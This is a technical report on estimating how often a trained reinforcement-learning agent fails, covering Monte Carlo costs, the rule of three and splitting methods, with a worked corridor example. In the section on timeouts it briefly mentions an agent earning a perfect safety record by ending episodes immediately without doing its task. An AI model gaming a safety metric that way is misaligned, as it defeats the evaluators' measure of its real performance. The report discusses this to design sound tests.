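# Estimating how often a reinforcement-learning agent fails before it reaches its goal

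## The probability to be estimated, and why running more episodes is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action. Before anyone relies on a policy to drive a car or control a robot, they need to know how often it fails. A good policy may fail only once in a hundred thousand attempts, so a test of ordinary size will seldom include a failure. Estimating such small probabilities is the subject of rare-event simulation. The main technique here is splitting, which came from particle physics in the middle of the twentieth century. Splitting copies the simulations that have come closer to failure and continues each copy with fresh randomness.

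Estimating a failure probability is easily confused with falsification and formal verification. It means working out how often the agent fails when gusts, sensor noise and other disturbances occur as often as the simulator's model of them implies. Falsification means searching for a single run in which the agent fails, and formal verification means trying to prove that no such run exists. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the three tasks, as does the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues). An engineer can learn from one crash what to repair, but very little about how often to expect such a crash, and proofs are hard to scale to large systems.

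### A trained agent is a Markov chain

A state is a full description of the simulated world at one moment, including where the agent is, how fast it is moving, and what everything around it is doing. An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting state until it reaches the goal, fails, or runs out of time. The failure set contains every state that counts as a failure, such as one where a car is touching a pedestrian, and the goal set contains every state that counts as success.

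Once training stops, the agent's policy is fixed. In each state the policy picks an action and the environment responds with its own probabilities, which together determine the probability of each next state. This is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such a process explicitly. Their neural network always picks the same action in the same state and their physics is deterministic, so all the chance comes from faults in which an action either fails to execute or executes twice. In other simulators the chance comes from noisy sensors or from other road users. If the policy carries a memory from one step to the next, that memory has to be part of the state, or the Markov property fails.

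The rest of this report uses two functions of the state. The survival probability, s(x), is the chance that the agent, in state x and following its fixed policy, reaches the goal before it fails. The failure probability, v(x), is the chance that it fails before it reaches the goal. When every episode ends in either failure or reaching the goal, v(x) = 1 − s(x).

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines success the same way for a robot that plans its own sequence of subgoals. An episode ends when the robot first enters either the goal set or the failure set. The paper also notes that s is an ordinary reinforcement-learning value function. If the reward is 1 on entering the goal set and 0 otherwise, without discounting, the total reward of an episode is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average total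 reward is the probability of success. Methods that learn value functions can therefore learn s, or v, from recorded episodes.

The failure probability obeys a simple equation. For any state x outside both sets,

v(x) = expected v(next state) = Σ P(x, y) · v(y),

where P(x, y) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step and the sum runs over all possible next states y. On the failure set v = 1, and on the goal set v = 0. The reasoning takes one step: the agent moves to some y, and by the Markov property its chance of failing from there is v(y), however it arrived.

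The equation can have more than one solution when an episode can go on forever. If the agent gets stuck in a state and stays there, the equation for that state is v = v, which any number satisfies, though the true failure probability is 0. Cameron (2022) proves in *Markov Chains* that, in general, the probability of ever reaching a set is the smallest non-negative solution. In the stuck state, s is also 0, so v and s no longer add up to 1.

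An engineer usually wants one number for the whole policy, which is the average of v over the states in which episodes start. A computer can solve the equation directly when there are few enough states, but generally not when the states are continuous. For two small control problems with continuous states, a pole balanced on a cart and a pendulum, Bacci and Parker group states into boxes and compute an upper bound on the failure probability for each box. For a simulator with many more variables, the practical method is to run episodes and count the failures.

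### A corridor with a known answer

An example helps because its failure probability can be calculated exactly. An agent walks along a corridor of numbered positions, starting at 10. It fails at 0 and reaches its goal at 20. At each step, it moves one position towards the goal with probability 0.75 and one position towards failure with probability 0.25.

This is the gambler's ruin, one of the oldest problems in probability, with money in place of position. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the general formula by conditioning on the first bet, and the same steps work here. Write v(i) for the failure probability at position i. The equation becomes

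v(i) = 0.75 · v(i+1) + 0.25 · v(i−1), with v(0) = 1 and v(20) = 0.

Rearranged, it reads v(i) − v(i+1) = ⅓ · [v(i−1) − v(i)]. Each step towards the goal lowers v by a third as much as the step before. Let A be the total fall over the first ten steps, from position 0 to position 10. The fall over the next ten is then A/3¹⁰, because every one of those steps is 3¹⁰ times smaller than its counterpart in the first ten. The two falls must add up to 1, since v goes from 1 to 0. And v(10) is exactly the second fall, the part still to come. So

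v(10) = (A/3¹⁰) / (A + A/3¹⁰) = 1/(1 + 3¹⁰) = 1/59,050.

That is about 17 failures per million episodes. The odds of failure to success are 1 to 3¹⁰, a form that dates from the seventeenth century. In the version that Pascal posed to Fermat, two players start with 12 tokens each, and their chances of winning each round are in the ratio 5 to 9. Pulskamp (2009), in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*, solves this problem and gets odds of 5¹² to 9¹².

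In the corridor, the failure probability is about 1 in 243 at position 5 and about 1 in 14.4 million at position 15. Moving the goal infinitely far away changes the probability at position 10 only from 1/59,050 to 1/59,049. Nearly all of the risk comes from an early run of bad steps, before the agent has drifted far from failure.

### Episodes that run out of time

Simulators cut long episodes short, so any estimate needs a rule for counting them. Bacci and Parker use the probability of entering the failure set within k steps, so an episode still running at step k counts as no failure. In their version of the equation, the failure probability with k steps left is the expected failure probability with k − 1 steps left, and outside the failure set it is 0 when no steps remain, so the time remaining is in effect part of the state.

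*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice and counts an episode as a failure if it misses the goal or exceeds a safety budget. The paper includes missed goals because an agent could otherwise get a perfect safety record by ending its episodes immediately, without ever doing its task. CORE-RL is one of several statistical testing tools for neural policies, and is meant for a buyer who receives a policy from a vendor and cannot look inside it.

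The choice of convention can greatly change the failure probability. The corridor agent needs about 20 steps on average. With a limit of 50 steps, roughly 0.42% of episodes are unfinished when time runs out. The failure probability stays just under 17 in a million under Bacci and Parker's convention, but is about 4,200 in a million under the CORE-RL convention, some 250 times higher.

The right convention depends on the harm. Corso and colleagues give requirements of both sorts. One is that two aircraft should never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment, and an encounter that the simulator stops early has not broken that rule. Another is that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its destination in the next 100 seconds, so being late breaks the rule. Where neither reading is obvious, it is sensible to report timeouts separately. From here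 on, the corridor has no time limit.

### What plain Monte Carlo costs

Plain Monte Carlo runs n independent episodes and estimates the true failure probability p as the fraction that fail. If each episode is scored 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, a single score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of the n scores, so it has mean p, variance p(1 − p)/n and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n).

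For rare failures that standard deviation is a misleading measure of quality, because it is small whenever p is small. An error of one in ten thousand sounds excellent until p turns out to be one in a million. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation divided by the probability being estimated:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on how many failures are observed, almost regardless of how many episodes it took to observe them. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and 1% requires about 10,000.

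*Policy Validation*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance policy that had three collisions in 10,000 simulated encounters. The standard error was only 0.000173, but the relative error was 0.578, or roughly 1/√3. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, ran from slightly below zero to 0.00064. It included impossible negative probabilities because it applied a bell-curve approximation to only three events. GS and colleagues avoid that approximation by using the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution of the failure count and has at least its stated coverage at any sample size.

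All of this assumes independent episodes. Independence is fairly easy to arrange in simulation, where GS and colleagues reset the simulator and draw a new starting state and new noise for each episode. It is harder to arrange on hardware. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot trials may share a setup or an operator. Fifty trials correlated in this way can provide much less information than fifty independent ones.

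For the corridor, a relative error of 0.1 requires n = 100 · (1 − p)/p episodes. Since (1 − p)/p is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, plain Monte Carlo needs exactly 5,904,900 episodes. A laptop can run these quickly when each episode is twenty coin flips. If each episode were a driving scenario that took one second to simulate, the test would take 68 days, or about 187 years for a policy a thousand times safer. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, puts the requirement for aeroplane-level safety at five years of simulation on 16 parallel machines. Adding machines shortens the test only in proportion to their number, and every tenfold reduction in the failure probability requires ten times as many episodes.

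### When the test finds no failures

Most tests of a good policy stop well short of such numbers and end with no failures at all. The estimate is then zero, which nobody should believe, but the clean record still limits how large p can plausibly be. If the true probability is p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

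(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the 3/n bound the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet met a particular complication. They credited the formula to Hanley and advised using it for more than 30 patients. With fewer, 3/n is slightly too high. *Physical AI* gives the exact bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, compared with 15% from 3/n, and 5.8% after 50, compared with 6%.

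The rule also gives a quick estimate of how many runs a test needs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses it to conclude that claiming a damage rate below 1% requires a few hundred runs in every test condition.

In the corridor, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 98.3% chance of showing no failure. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 0.3%, about 177 times the true value. Lowering the bound to the true value of 1/59,050 would take some 177,000 episodes in a row without a failure. The agent has only a 5% chance of achieving this, because it fails three times on average in that many episodes. A test that allows no failures will usually pass only policies whose failure probability is well below the claimed limit.

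The bound is also not an estimate. A fleet forecast based on 0.3% would predict 3,000 failures per million episodes, whereas the corridor agent produces 17. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper bounds this way, because a figure chosen for caution can backfire when it is used in a further prediction or decision. It proposes a Bayesian approach instead, with a prior distribution that states openly what people already know about the risk. That is reasonable when there is a track record, but a newly trained network often has none, and the estimate may then depend mostly on the prior.

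Plain Monte Carlo also discards information about how close each episode came to failure. About one corridor episode in 243 falls back as far as position 5, so a test of 1,000 episodes will typically contain four that came halfway to failure. The method scores those four as zeros, the same as episodes that went straight to the goal. An agent at position 5 is about 243 times as likely to fail as one at position 10, and splitting starts its extra simulations from states like position 5.

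## Splitting with fixed thresholds, 1951 to 1999

Splitting began in the study of radiation shields. A neutron that enters a slab of shielding collides with atoms until it bounces back out, is absorbed, or emerges on the far side. A good shield lets very few neutrons through, so a plain simulation spends nearly all its time on neutrons that never reach the far side. In *Particle histories for plane slabs* (1948), Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for a compromise between simulating many simple particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones. Kahn and Theodore Harris then described splitting in *Monte Carlo method* (1951), the proceedings of a 1949 symposium in Los Angeles, edited by Householder, Forsythe and Germond.

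Their rule, as Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues quote it in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999), applies whenever a particle moves from a less important region to a more important one, such as deeper into the shield. The computer replaces the particle with two in the same place, each with half the original's weight, and the two then move independently. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, credit the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. They pair splitting with Russian roulette, which randomly removes some particles in unimportant regions and gives the rest extra weight to compensate.

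Kahn and Mann also explain when splitting is preferable to importance sampling, which alters the simulation's probabilities so that the rare event becomes common. Altering them is hard when the simulator is a complicated process that produces samples and nobody can write its probabilities down. A driving simulator with a neural policy is one example. Splitting only requires observing which region a particle enters and deciding how many copies to make.

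Telecommunications engineers took up the idea in the 1990s to study buffer overflows, in which data packets arrive faster than a switch can forward them and the queue outgrows its storage. In 1991 Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano introduced RESTART, short for "repetitive simulation trials after reaching thresholds". A RESTART simulation splits every time it rises above a threshold, even one it has crossed before, and most of the copies stop when they fall back below the threshold where they began. A later version lets these copies run longer, and Budde and Hartmanns independently replicated the experiments on it in *Replicating RESTART with Prolonged Retrials*. The simpler version described below splits a simulation only the first time it reaches each threshold. Kahn and Harris had mentioned both approaches.

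### The product formula and the algorithm

Researchers still call the simulations particles, even when each one is a car or a queue. An importance function gives every state a number that says how close the state is to failure, and a threshold is a value of that function at which particles split. Someone chooses m thresholds in advance, the last of which is failure itself. A particle has to cross all of them to fail, so

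p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ,

where p₁ is the chance of crossing the first threshold before reaching the goal, p₂ is the chance that a particle which has crossed the first goes on to cross the second, and so on. Six factors of 0.1 make one in a million. No factor is small, so each is cheap to estimate, provided there are particles at the previous threshold to estimate it from. Splitting supplies them:

1. Start N particles from the starting state, each with weight 1.
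2. Advance each particle until it reaches the goal or crosses the next threshold. Drop it if it reaches the goal.
3. When a particle crosses a threshold short of failure, save its complete state, its weight and the number of the threshold. Start R copies from the saved state. Each copy gets 1/R of the saved weight and its own new random numbers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the copies. A particle that jumps over two thresholds in one step has crossed both, and splits for both.
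5. When a particle fails, add its weight to a running total.
6. When no particles are left, divide the total by N.

If R is the same at every threshold, each failed particle ends with weight 1/Rᵐ⁻¹. The estimate is then the number of failed particles divided by N · Rᵐ⁻¹, the number that would have failed if every copy had crossed every threshold.

### What the simulator must allow

Step 3 requires a simulator that can save a state, restart from it, and continue with new random numbers. Many simulators lack one of these abilities.

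The saved state must be complete, as defined in the previous section, including the policy's memory, the time elapsed and the hidden intentions of simulated road users. If the program restores the car but resets the policy's memory, the copies continue a situation that never occurred, and adding more particles will not correct the resulting error in the estimate. Splitting in this form also works only in simulation, because nobody can return a real car and the traffic around it to where they were two seconds ago.

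The need for fresh randomness in each copy is easier to overlook. Simulators often store the state of their random-number generator with the rest of the simulation state, so that a run can be reproduced exactly. If all R copies inherit the same generator state, they follow the same trajectory, and running them takes R times the computation of a single copy but provides no more information. The copies also follow the same trajectory when all the randomness enters at the start of an episode, for example in a randomly drawn road layout, and the rest is deterministic.

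Splitting can be adapted to problems that have no sequence of steps to continue. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (Ansari, Mazhari and colleagues, 2020) estimates the chance that a power grid has too few working generators to meet demand. Each sample is one random draw of which generators work. The method changes a saved draw at random, one power station at a time, and keeps the new version only if it is still past the threshold. At a demand of 2,850 megawatts, plain Monte Carlo needed 3,250,800 evaluations for a relative error of 10%. Splitting used 34,238 evaluations and gave an estimate about 8% lower.

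### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value. The proof that splitting is unbiased uses only the equation for v in the previous section. Let each particle have a value w · v(x), its weight times the failure probability of its current state. The N starting particles have a total value of N · p.

- A step from x to a random next state leaves the expected value unchanged, because v(x) equals the expected v of the next state.
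- A split leaves the value exactly unchanged, because R copies worth (w/R) · v(x) each add up to w · v(x).
- At the end v is 1 for each particle that failed and 0 for each that reached the goal, so the total value is the total weight of the failures.

The expected total weight of the failures is therefore N · p, and dividing by N gives p. Copies of one parent share a history, so they tend to succeed or fail together, but the expectation of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are independent. The argument requires that every particle eventually stops.

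Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, prove the same result by working forward from one threshold to the next. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, show that the estimate is unbiased if and only if the copies' shares of the parent's weight add up to 1 on average, so the number of copies can be random. Unbiasedness also extends beyond probability estimates. Botev and L'Ecuyer (2019), in *Sampling via Splitting*, note that most analyses of these algorithms consist of proving unbiasedness for any quantity that can be non-zero only when the rare event occurs, such as the severity of a crash.

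The proof holds for any thresholds and any number of copies. If these are chosen badly, the estimates are still correct on average, but they vary more, sometimes so much that a single estimate is useless.

### How many copies to make

Suppose a particle at any threshold has the same chance q of crossing the next one, and each crossing produces R copies. On average Rq of the copies cross the next threshold, so the expected number of crossings changes by a factor of (Rq)ᵏ over k further thresholds. This is a branching process, the standard model of a population whose members each have a random number of offspring. If Rq is above 1, the population grows exponentially, and the computer uses all its time simulating the descendants of a few early particles. If Rq is below 1, the population dies out and the estimate is usually zero. The expected population stays constant only when R = 1/q, because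 then one copy in R crosses the next threshold on average.

Glasserman and colleagues prove that this choice is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as failure becomes rarer, the error for a given amount of computing shrinks at the best possible exponential rate. Earlier practice was consistent with this result. Kahn and Harris's rule has q = 1/2 and R = 2, and the Villén-Altamiranos recommended q of about 0.135 and R of about 7.4.

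Tests by Glasserman and colleagues show how much the wrong number of copies can reduce an estimate's accuracy. In one, they estimated the probability that a queue would reach length 40 before the system emptied, which they knew from solving the equations directly to be 2.02 × 10⁻¹⁵. The best number of copies was about 5.4. With 5 copies, 500 seconds of computing completed 490,000 independent replications and gave an estimate of 1.98 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a margin of error of 6.2%. With 8 copies, the same time was enough for only 1,150 replications, and the margin grew to 34%. With 3 copies, the estimate was less than half the true value and the margin was 182%.

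When 1/q is not a whole number, rounding it can cause a similar problem if there are many thresholds. Glasserman and colleagues placed a threshold at every unit of queue length, which made the ideal number of copies 2.33. When they rounded down to 2, an average of about 0.001 particles reached the fortieth threshold. Randomly using 3 copies a third of the time and 2 otherwise raised that average to 0.44 and cut the margin of error from 20% to 6.3%.

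In practice nobody knows q beforehand. Ansari and colleagues describe three ways to set the effort. The rule discussed so far, which makes a fixed number of copies per crossing, is the only one under which the total number of copies can grow out of control.

Fixed-effort splitting runs the same number of simulations, N, at every stage and divides them as evenly as possible among the states that crossed the last threshold. If 444 of 4,000 simulations cross, 440 of the crossing states get 9 copies each and the other 4 get 10. The estimate is the product of the fractions that cross at each stage. The amount of computation is predictable, but if no simulation crosses a threshold, the estimate is zero.

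With a fixed number of successes, each stage continues until, say, 400 particles have crossed the threshold. The population then cannot die out, but a stage may take far longer than expected. Because each stage stops on a success, the raw fraction of successes is slightly too high on average. If s successes took n runs, and all runs had the same chance of success, (s − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that chance.

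Fixed copies have the practical advantage that the computer stores only a few states at a time. It can follow one particle and all its descendants to the end before starting the next, as Glasserman and colleagues did. The other two rules work through one stage at a time and must keep the states that crossed until the next stage begins. If a simulator's saved states are small, fixed effort is usually the safer choice.

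### The corridor with five thresholds

The corridor agent of the previous section starts at position 10, fails at 0 and reaches its goal at 20. Thresholds at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 divide the way to failure into five stages of two positions each. From position 10, the chance of reaching 8 before 20 is

(3¹⁰ − 1)/(3¹² − 1) = 0.11111,

and the later stages are even closer to 1/9. The product of all five is the exact answer, 1/59,050.

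With N simulations per stage, the plain Monte Carlo formula gives each stage a squared relative error of (1 − q)/(Nq), which is 8/N when q is 1/9. The agent moves one position at a time, so every particle that crosses a threshold is in exactly the same state, and the five stages are independent experiments. When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors add, nearly enough:

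squared relative error ≈ 5 · 8/N = 40/N.

A relative error of 10% requires 40/N = 0.01, so N = 4,000, or 20,000 partial runs in total. Lagnoux and Lezaud's variance formula gives the same 40/N when each crossing produces a fixed 9 copies. Plain Monte Carlo needed 5,904,900 episodes for this precision.

The partial runs average about 24 steps, compared with 20 for a full episode from position 10, because most particles released near failure walk all the way back to the goal. Even so, the total is about 489,000 steps instead of 118 million. At one second per full episode, the test takes just under seven hours instead of 68 days.

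Splitting's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failure becomes rarer. If the start moves to position 16 and the goal to 26, failure becomes 729 times less likely, so plain Monte Carlo needs 729 times as many episodes. Splitting, now with eight thresholds, needs 6,400 simulations in each of eight stages, or 51,200 partial runs, about two and a half times as many as before.

The wrong number of copies makes the estimate worse even in a corridor this short. Starting from 4,000 particles, making 2 copies at every crossing takes about 5,100 partial runs, but only about one particle reaches failure, and the relative error is 103%. Making 20 copies reduces the relative error to 6% but takes about 174,000 runs. With 9 copies, the same number of runs would have reduced the error to 3.4%.

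Stopping runs that are heading back to the goal also saves computation. Glasserman and colleagues dropped any run whose queue fell 10 below its starting length and counted it as not having crossed the next threshold. In a test where the queue had to reach 80, this shortened the average run from 75 steps to 17 and reduced the margin of error from 22% to 12%. But it introduces a small bias, because a few of the dropped runs would have crossed later. Russian roulette saves similar work without this bias.

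### Dean and Dupuis's stability condition

In the corridor, a particle has nearly the same chance of crossing each threshold. Elsewhere the chance varies, and a copying rule that works in one part of the state space may produce far too many particles in another. Dean and Dupuis worked out when a scheme with a fixed copying rule is stable, meaning that the number of particles grows more slowly than exponentially as failure becomes rarer.

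Their theory covers problems where the failure probability shrinks exponentially as some parameter grows, such as the size of a buffer. Every route then has a decay rate, which measures how quickly the probability of following that route shrinks. The rate is zero for the route that the system tends to take by itself. Splitting is stable if and only if, between any two points, the logarithm of the number of copies that a particle gains on the way does not exceed the lowest decay rate of any route between them. In the paper's terms, a multiple of the importance function has to be a "subsolution" of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which the lowest decay rate itself satisfies. The multiplier is the logarithm of the expected number of copies per split, divided by the spacing of the thresholds.

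In the corridor, moving two positions towards failure reduces the probability by a factor of 9, so the condition allows up to 9 copies per threshold. With 10 copies, the population grows by a ninth at every stage, which multiplies it by only about 1.7 over five thresholds but by nearly 200 over fifty.

Stability alone does not guarantee an improvement on plain Monte Carlo, which is itself a stable scheme that makes one copy at each threshold. Dean and Dupuis therefore also show that, among stable schemes, the variance shrinks faster the larger the subsolution is at the starting state. The best schemes are those where it equals the true cost of reaching failure from there. Subsolutions can be much easier to find than the solution, so an engineer with a good model of the system can design a stable scheme without knowing v. For a neural policy in a large simulator, usually nobody can write down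 the costs, and fixed effort is the practical protection against an explosion in the number of copies.

Dean and Dupuis also point out that splitting can harm an estimate less than importance sampling can. A particle's weight never exceeds 1, whereas the correction factors in importance sampling have no upper limit, so one unusual run can dominate the estimate.

### When states on the same threshold differ

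Splitting is harder in most simulators than in the corridor because particles can cross a threshold in many different states. If the importance function is the distance to a pedestrian, a car at walking pace and a car at full speed get the same number of copies when they cross the ten-metre threshold, even though the slow car has almost no chance of hitting the pedestrian.

Lagnoux and Lezaud give an example with a single intermediate threshold that has two parts. Half of all particles reach the first part, where the chance of going on to fail is 1 in 1,000. Another 1% reach the second part, where the chance is 1 in 10. The failure probability is 0.5 · 0.001 + 0.01 · 0.1 = 0.0015. The second part accounts for two thirds of that probability but only about 2% of the crossings, so nearly all the copies start from the first part, where failure is much less likely.

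Making more copies at each crossing does not fix this. By their variance formula, the squared relative error with N initial particles is always at least about 43.7/N. If every state on the threshold were equally dangerous, this lower limit would be 0.96/N. The uneven threshold therefore requires about 45 times as many initial particles to reach the same limit, because the estimate depends on how many of them reach the dangerous part. The solution is to draw each threshold through states with equal failure probability, which makes v itself the ideal importance function.

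Glasserman and colleagues met the same difficulty in a system of two queues, where jobs leaving the first join the second. They estimated the chance that the second queue reaches length 100 before the system empties, using thresholds on that queue's length alone. When the second queue was the bottleneck, the method worked, giving an estimate of 9.73 × 10⁻³¹ for a true probability of 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰.

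When the first queue was the bottleneck, the estimate was 40 times too low. Theory suggests that the second queue then overflows after the first has grown very long and drained into it. Most particles crossed the halfway threshold with a nearly empty first queue, so the copies started from states that seldom lead to overflow. The margin of error was 188%, but the true value was still about 14 times the top of that interval. The estimator was unbiased, because a very rare run that followed that route would have given a huge overestimate to balance the many low ones. Glasserman and colleagues concluded that in problems with several dimensions, choosing good thresholds requires some understanding of how the rare event happens.

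## Thresholds chosen during the simulation, from 2007

Splitting with fixed thresholds works best when every stage has the same chance of success. In the corridor, a formula supplied thresholds with a chance of 1/9 each, but placing them that well in a driving simulator requires knowing how the failure probability changes from state to state, which is close to knowing the answer already. Evenly spaced thresholds can leave one stage with a chance of 1 in 2 and the next with a chance of 1 in 10,000, where a few thousand particles will probably all stop.

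One remedy is a trial run to find the thresholds. In a 2000 thesis, Garvels recommended spending about 10% of the computing on this and the rest on ordinary splitting. Adaptive multilevel splitting, the method in Cérou and Guyader's *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (2007), sets each threshold from the particles' scores during the same run that produces the estimate.

### The algorithm

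The user chooses an importance function, the number of particles N, and the number k to discard in each round. (In Cérou and Guyader's paper, k is the number kept.)

1. Run N complete episodes from the starting state. Score each one by the highest value of the importance function it reached, which is its closest approach to failure. Set the estimate to 1.
2. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If that score already counts as failure, go to step 6.
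3. Discard the k particles with scores at or below the threshold, and multiply the estimate by 1 − k/N.
4. Replace each discarded particle. Pick a survivor at random, copy its run up to the first state past the threshold, and continue from there with fresh randomness until the episode ends.
5. Score the new runs and return to step 2.
6. Multiply the estimate by the fraction of particles that failed.

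The factor 1 − k/N is the fraction of particles that passed the new threshold, so it estimates the chance of passing this threshold after passing the previous one. Unlike older *splitting* methods, which estimated these chances for fixed thresholds, this method fixes the chances in advance and uses the particles to find the thresholds. Chemists now use it to study rare changes in molecules, and *Approximating committor functions* (2026) likewise describes each round as placing a surface that a known fraction of the particles cross.

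Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian, and the importance function is 20 minus the gap between them in metres, so a collision scores 20. The scores below are invented, with N = 8 and k = 2.

| Particle | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 8.4 (from E) | 8.4 |
| B | 4.6 | 5.0 (from H) | 12.6 (from D) |
| C | 5.2 | 5.2 | 16.2 (from G) |
| D | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
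| E | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| F | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| G | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| H | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Estimate so far | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |

In round 1 the second-lowest score is 4.6, so A and B are discarded. E and H are chosen at random to replace A and B respectively. The new A starts from the first state in which E scored above 4.6, with the same speeds and positions. That state had a score of 4.9, and the new A reaches a highest score of 8.4. The new B starts from the state in which H first passed 4.6. H went on to score 14.5, but the new B's highest score is 5.0.

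In round 2 the two lowest scores are 5.0 and 5.2, so the program removes C and the new B, which lasted only one round. Their replacements start from the states in which D and G first passed 5.2. The lowest score has now risen from 3.1 to 6.0. If the program stopped after 30 rounds with seven of the eight particles in collision, the estimate would be 0.75³⁰ · 7/8, or about 0.00016. Eight particles are enough to show the steps but too few for a useful estimate, since the relative error would exceed 100% even in ideal conditions.

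### Discarding one particle at a time

The method is called the last-particle algorithm when k = 1. Walter (2015) describes its unusually simple statistics in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*.

For a particle with score S, let T be minus the natural logarithm of the chance that a new episode scores higher than S. If scores vary continuously, T has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the simulator. Failure corresponds to T = −log p. The first threshold advances by the smallest of N independent values of T, which is exponential with mean 1/N. Because exponential variables are memoryless, the distances by which the survivors and the replacement exceed the threshold are again N independent exponential variables with mean 1, so the next advance has the same distribution. The number of rounds M needed to reach −log p therefore has a Poisson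 distribution with mean −N log p.

The estimate is (1 − 1/N)ᴹ. The standard formula for the average of a power of this kind gives

mean = exp(−N(−log p)/N) = p,

variance = p² · (p^(−1/N) − 1).

Dividing the variance by p² gives the squared relative error, which is about −log(p)/N when N is large, compared with about 1/(Np) for plain Monte Carlo. When p is one in a million, these are 13.8/N and 1,000,000/N. A relative error of 10% requires about 1,390 particles and 19,200 rounds, with one new partial run per round, compared with about 100 million episodes for plain Monte Carlo.

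Nineteen thousand rounds in sequence are a poor fit for parallel machines, so it matters how much a larger k costs. If each round keeps a fraction θ of the particles and the last round ends exactly at failure, Cérou and Guyader's variance formula gives

squared relative error ≈ (log p / log θ) · (1 − θ)/(θN).

The first factor is the number of rounds. With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, discarding one particle per round (k = 1) gives a relative error of 11.8% after about 13,800 rounds of one run each. Discarding a quarter of the particles per round (k = 250) gives 12.7% after 48 rounds of 250 runs, or about 12,000 runs. The smaller number of runs nearly offsets the larger error, so k = 250 is almost as efficient as k = 1, and 250 machines can share each round. Discarding 90% at a time takes about 50% more computing for the same accuracy.

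Choosing thresholds during the simulation also takes more memory, as Jegourel, Legay and colleagues (2015) point out in *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers*. The next threshold is not known in advance, so the program has to store whole runs, whereas with fixed thresholds it has to store only the states that crossed them. Jegourel and colleagues suggest running the adaptive method first with a high rejection rate, then using the resulting thresholds for a fixed-threshold run spread over many machines. A program can also save memory by storing only the states in which a run set a new highest score, because the first state past any threshold is always one of those.

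### What the ideal variance assumes

*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (Bréhier, 2015) states the two assumptions behind these figures. Scores must have a continuous distribution, so that no two particles tie, and the program must be able to draw each replacement independently from all the runs that would pass the threshold.

Restarting from a survivor's state does not usually satisfy the second assumption, because the copy inherits whatever made that state more or less dangerous than others at the threshold. The assumption holds when every state at the threshold has the same chance of failure, as in a one-dimensional process that moves continuously or any process whose importance function is v itself. For other importance functions, the variance can be much larger. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows that splitting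 has some relative variance that no choice of thresholds can remove. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, give the ideal figure as the best that splitting can achieve.

The adaptive method chooses the threshold values but not the quantity they apply to. In the two-queue problem of the previous section, adaptive thresholds on the second queue's length would still start most copies with a nearly empty first queue.

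Adaptive thresholds perform almost as well as fixed ones on the same importance function. Cérou and Guyader proved for one-dimensional processes that the estimate converges to p as N grows and that the distribution of its errors approaches a bell curve. Fixed thresholds achieve the same variance as that curve only when they are perfectly spaced. Adaptive thresholds also require sorting the scores. In Cérou and Guyader's test on random motion with a downward drift, where the true probability was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, 20,000 particles gave an error of about 5%.

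The bell curve justifies the usual confidence intervals, and later work established it in other cases. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, proved it for any fixed k under the ideal assumptions. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) treats the version that restarts one trajectory per round. Bréhier's own result is that, under the ideal assumptions, the chance of an error above any given size shrinks exponentially as N grows, and faster than for plain Monte Carlo. These results all concern large N and don't establish how many particles a particular simulator needs.

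### Why the estimate is unbiased, and how ties spoil it

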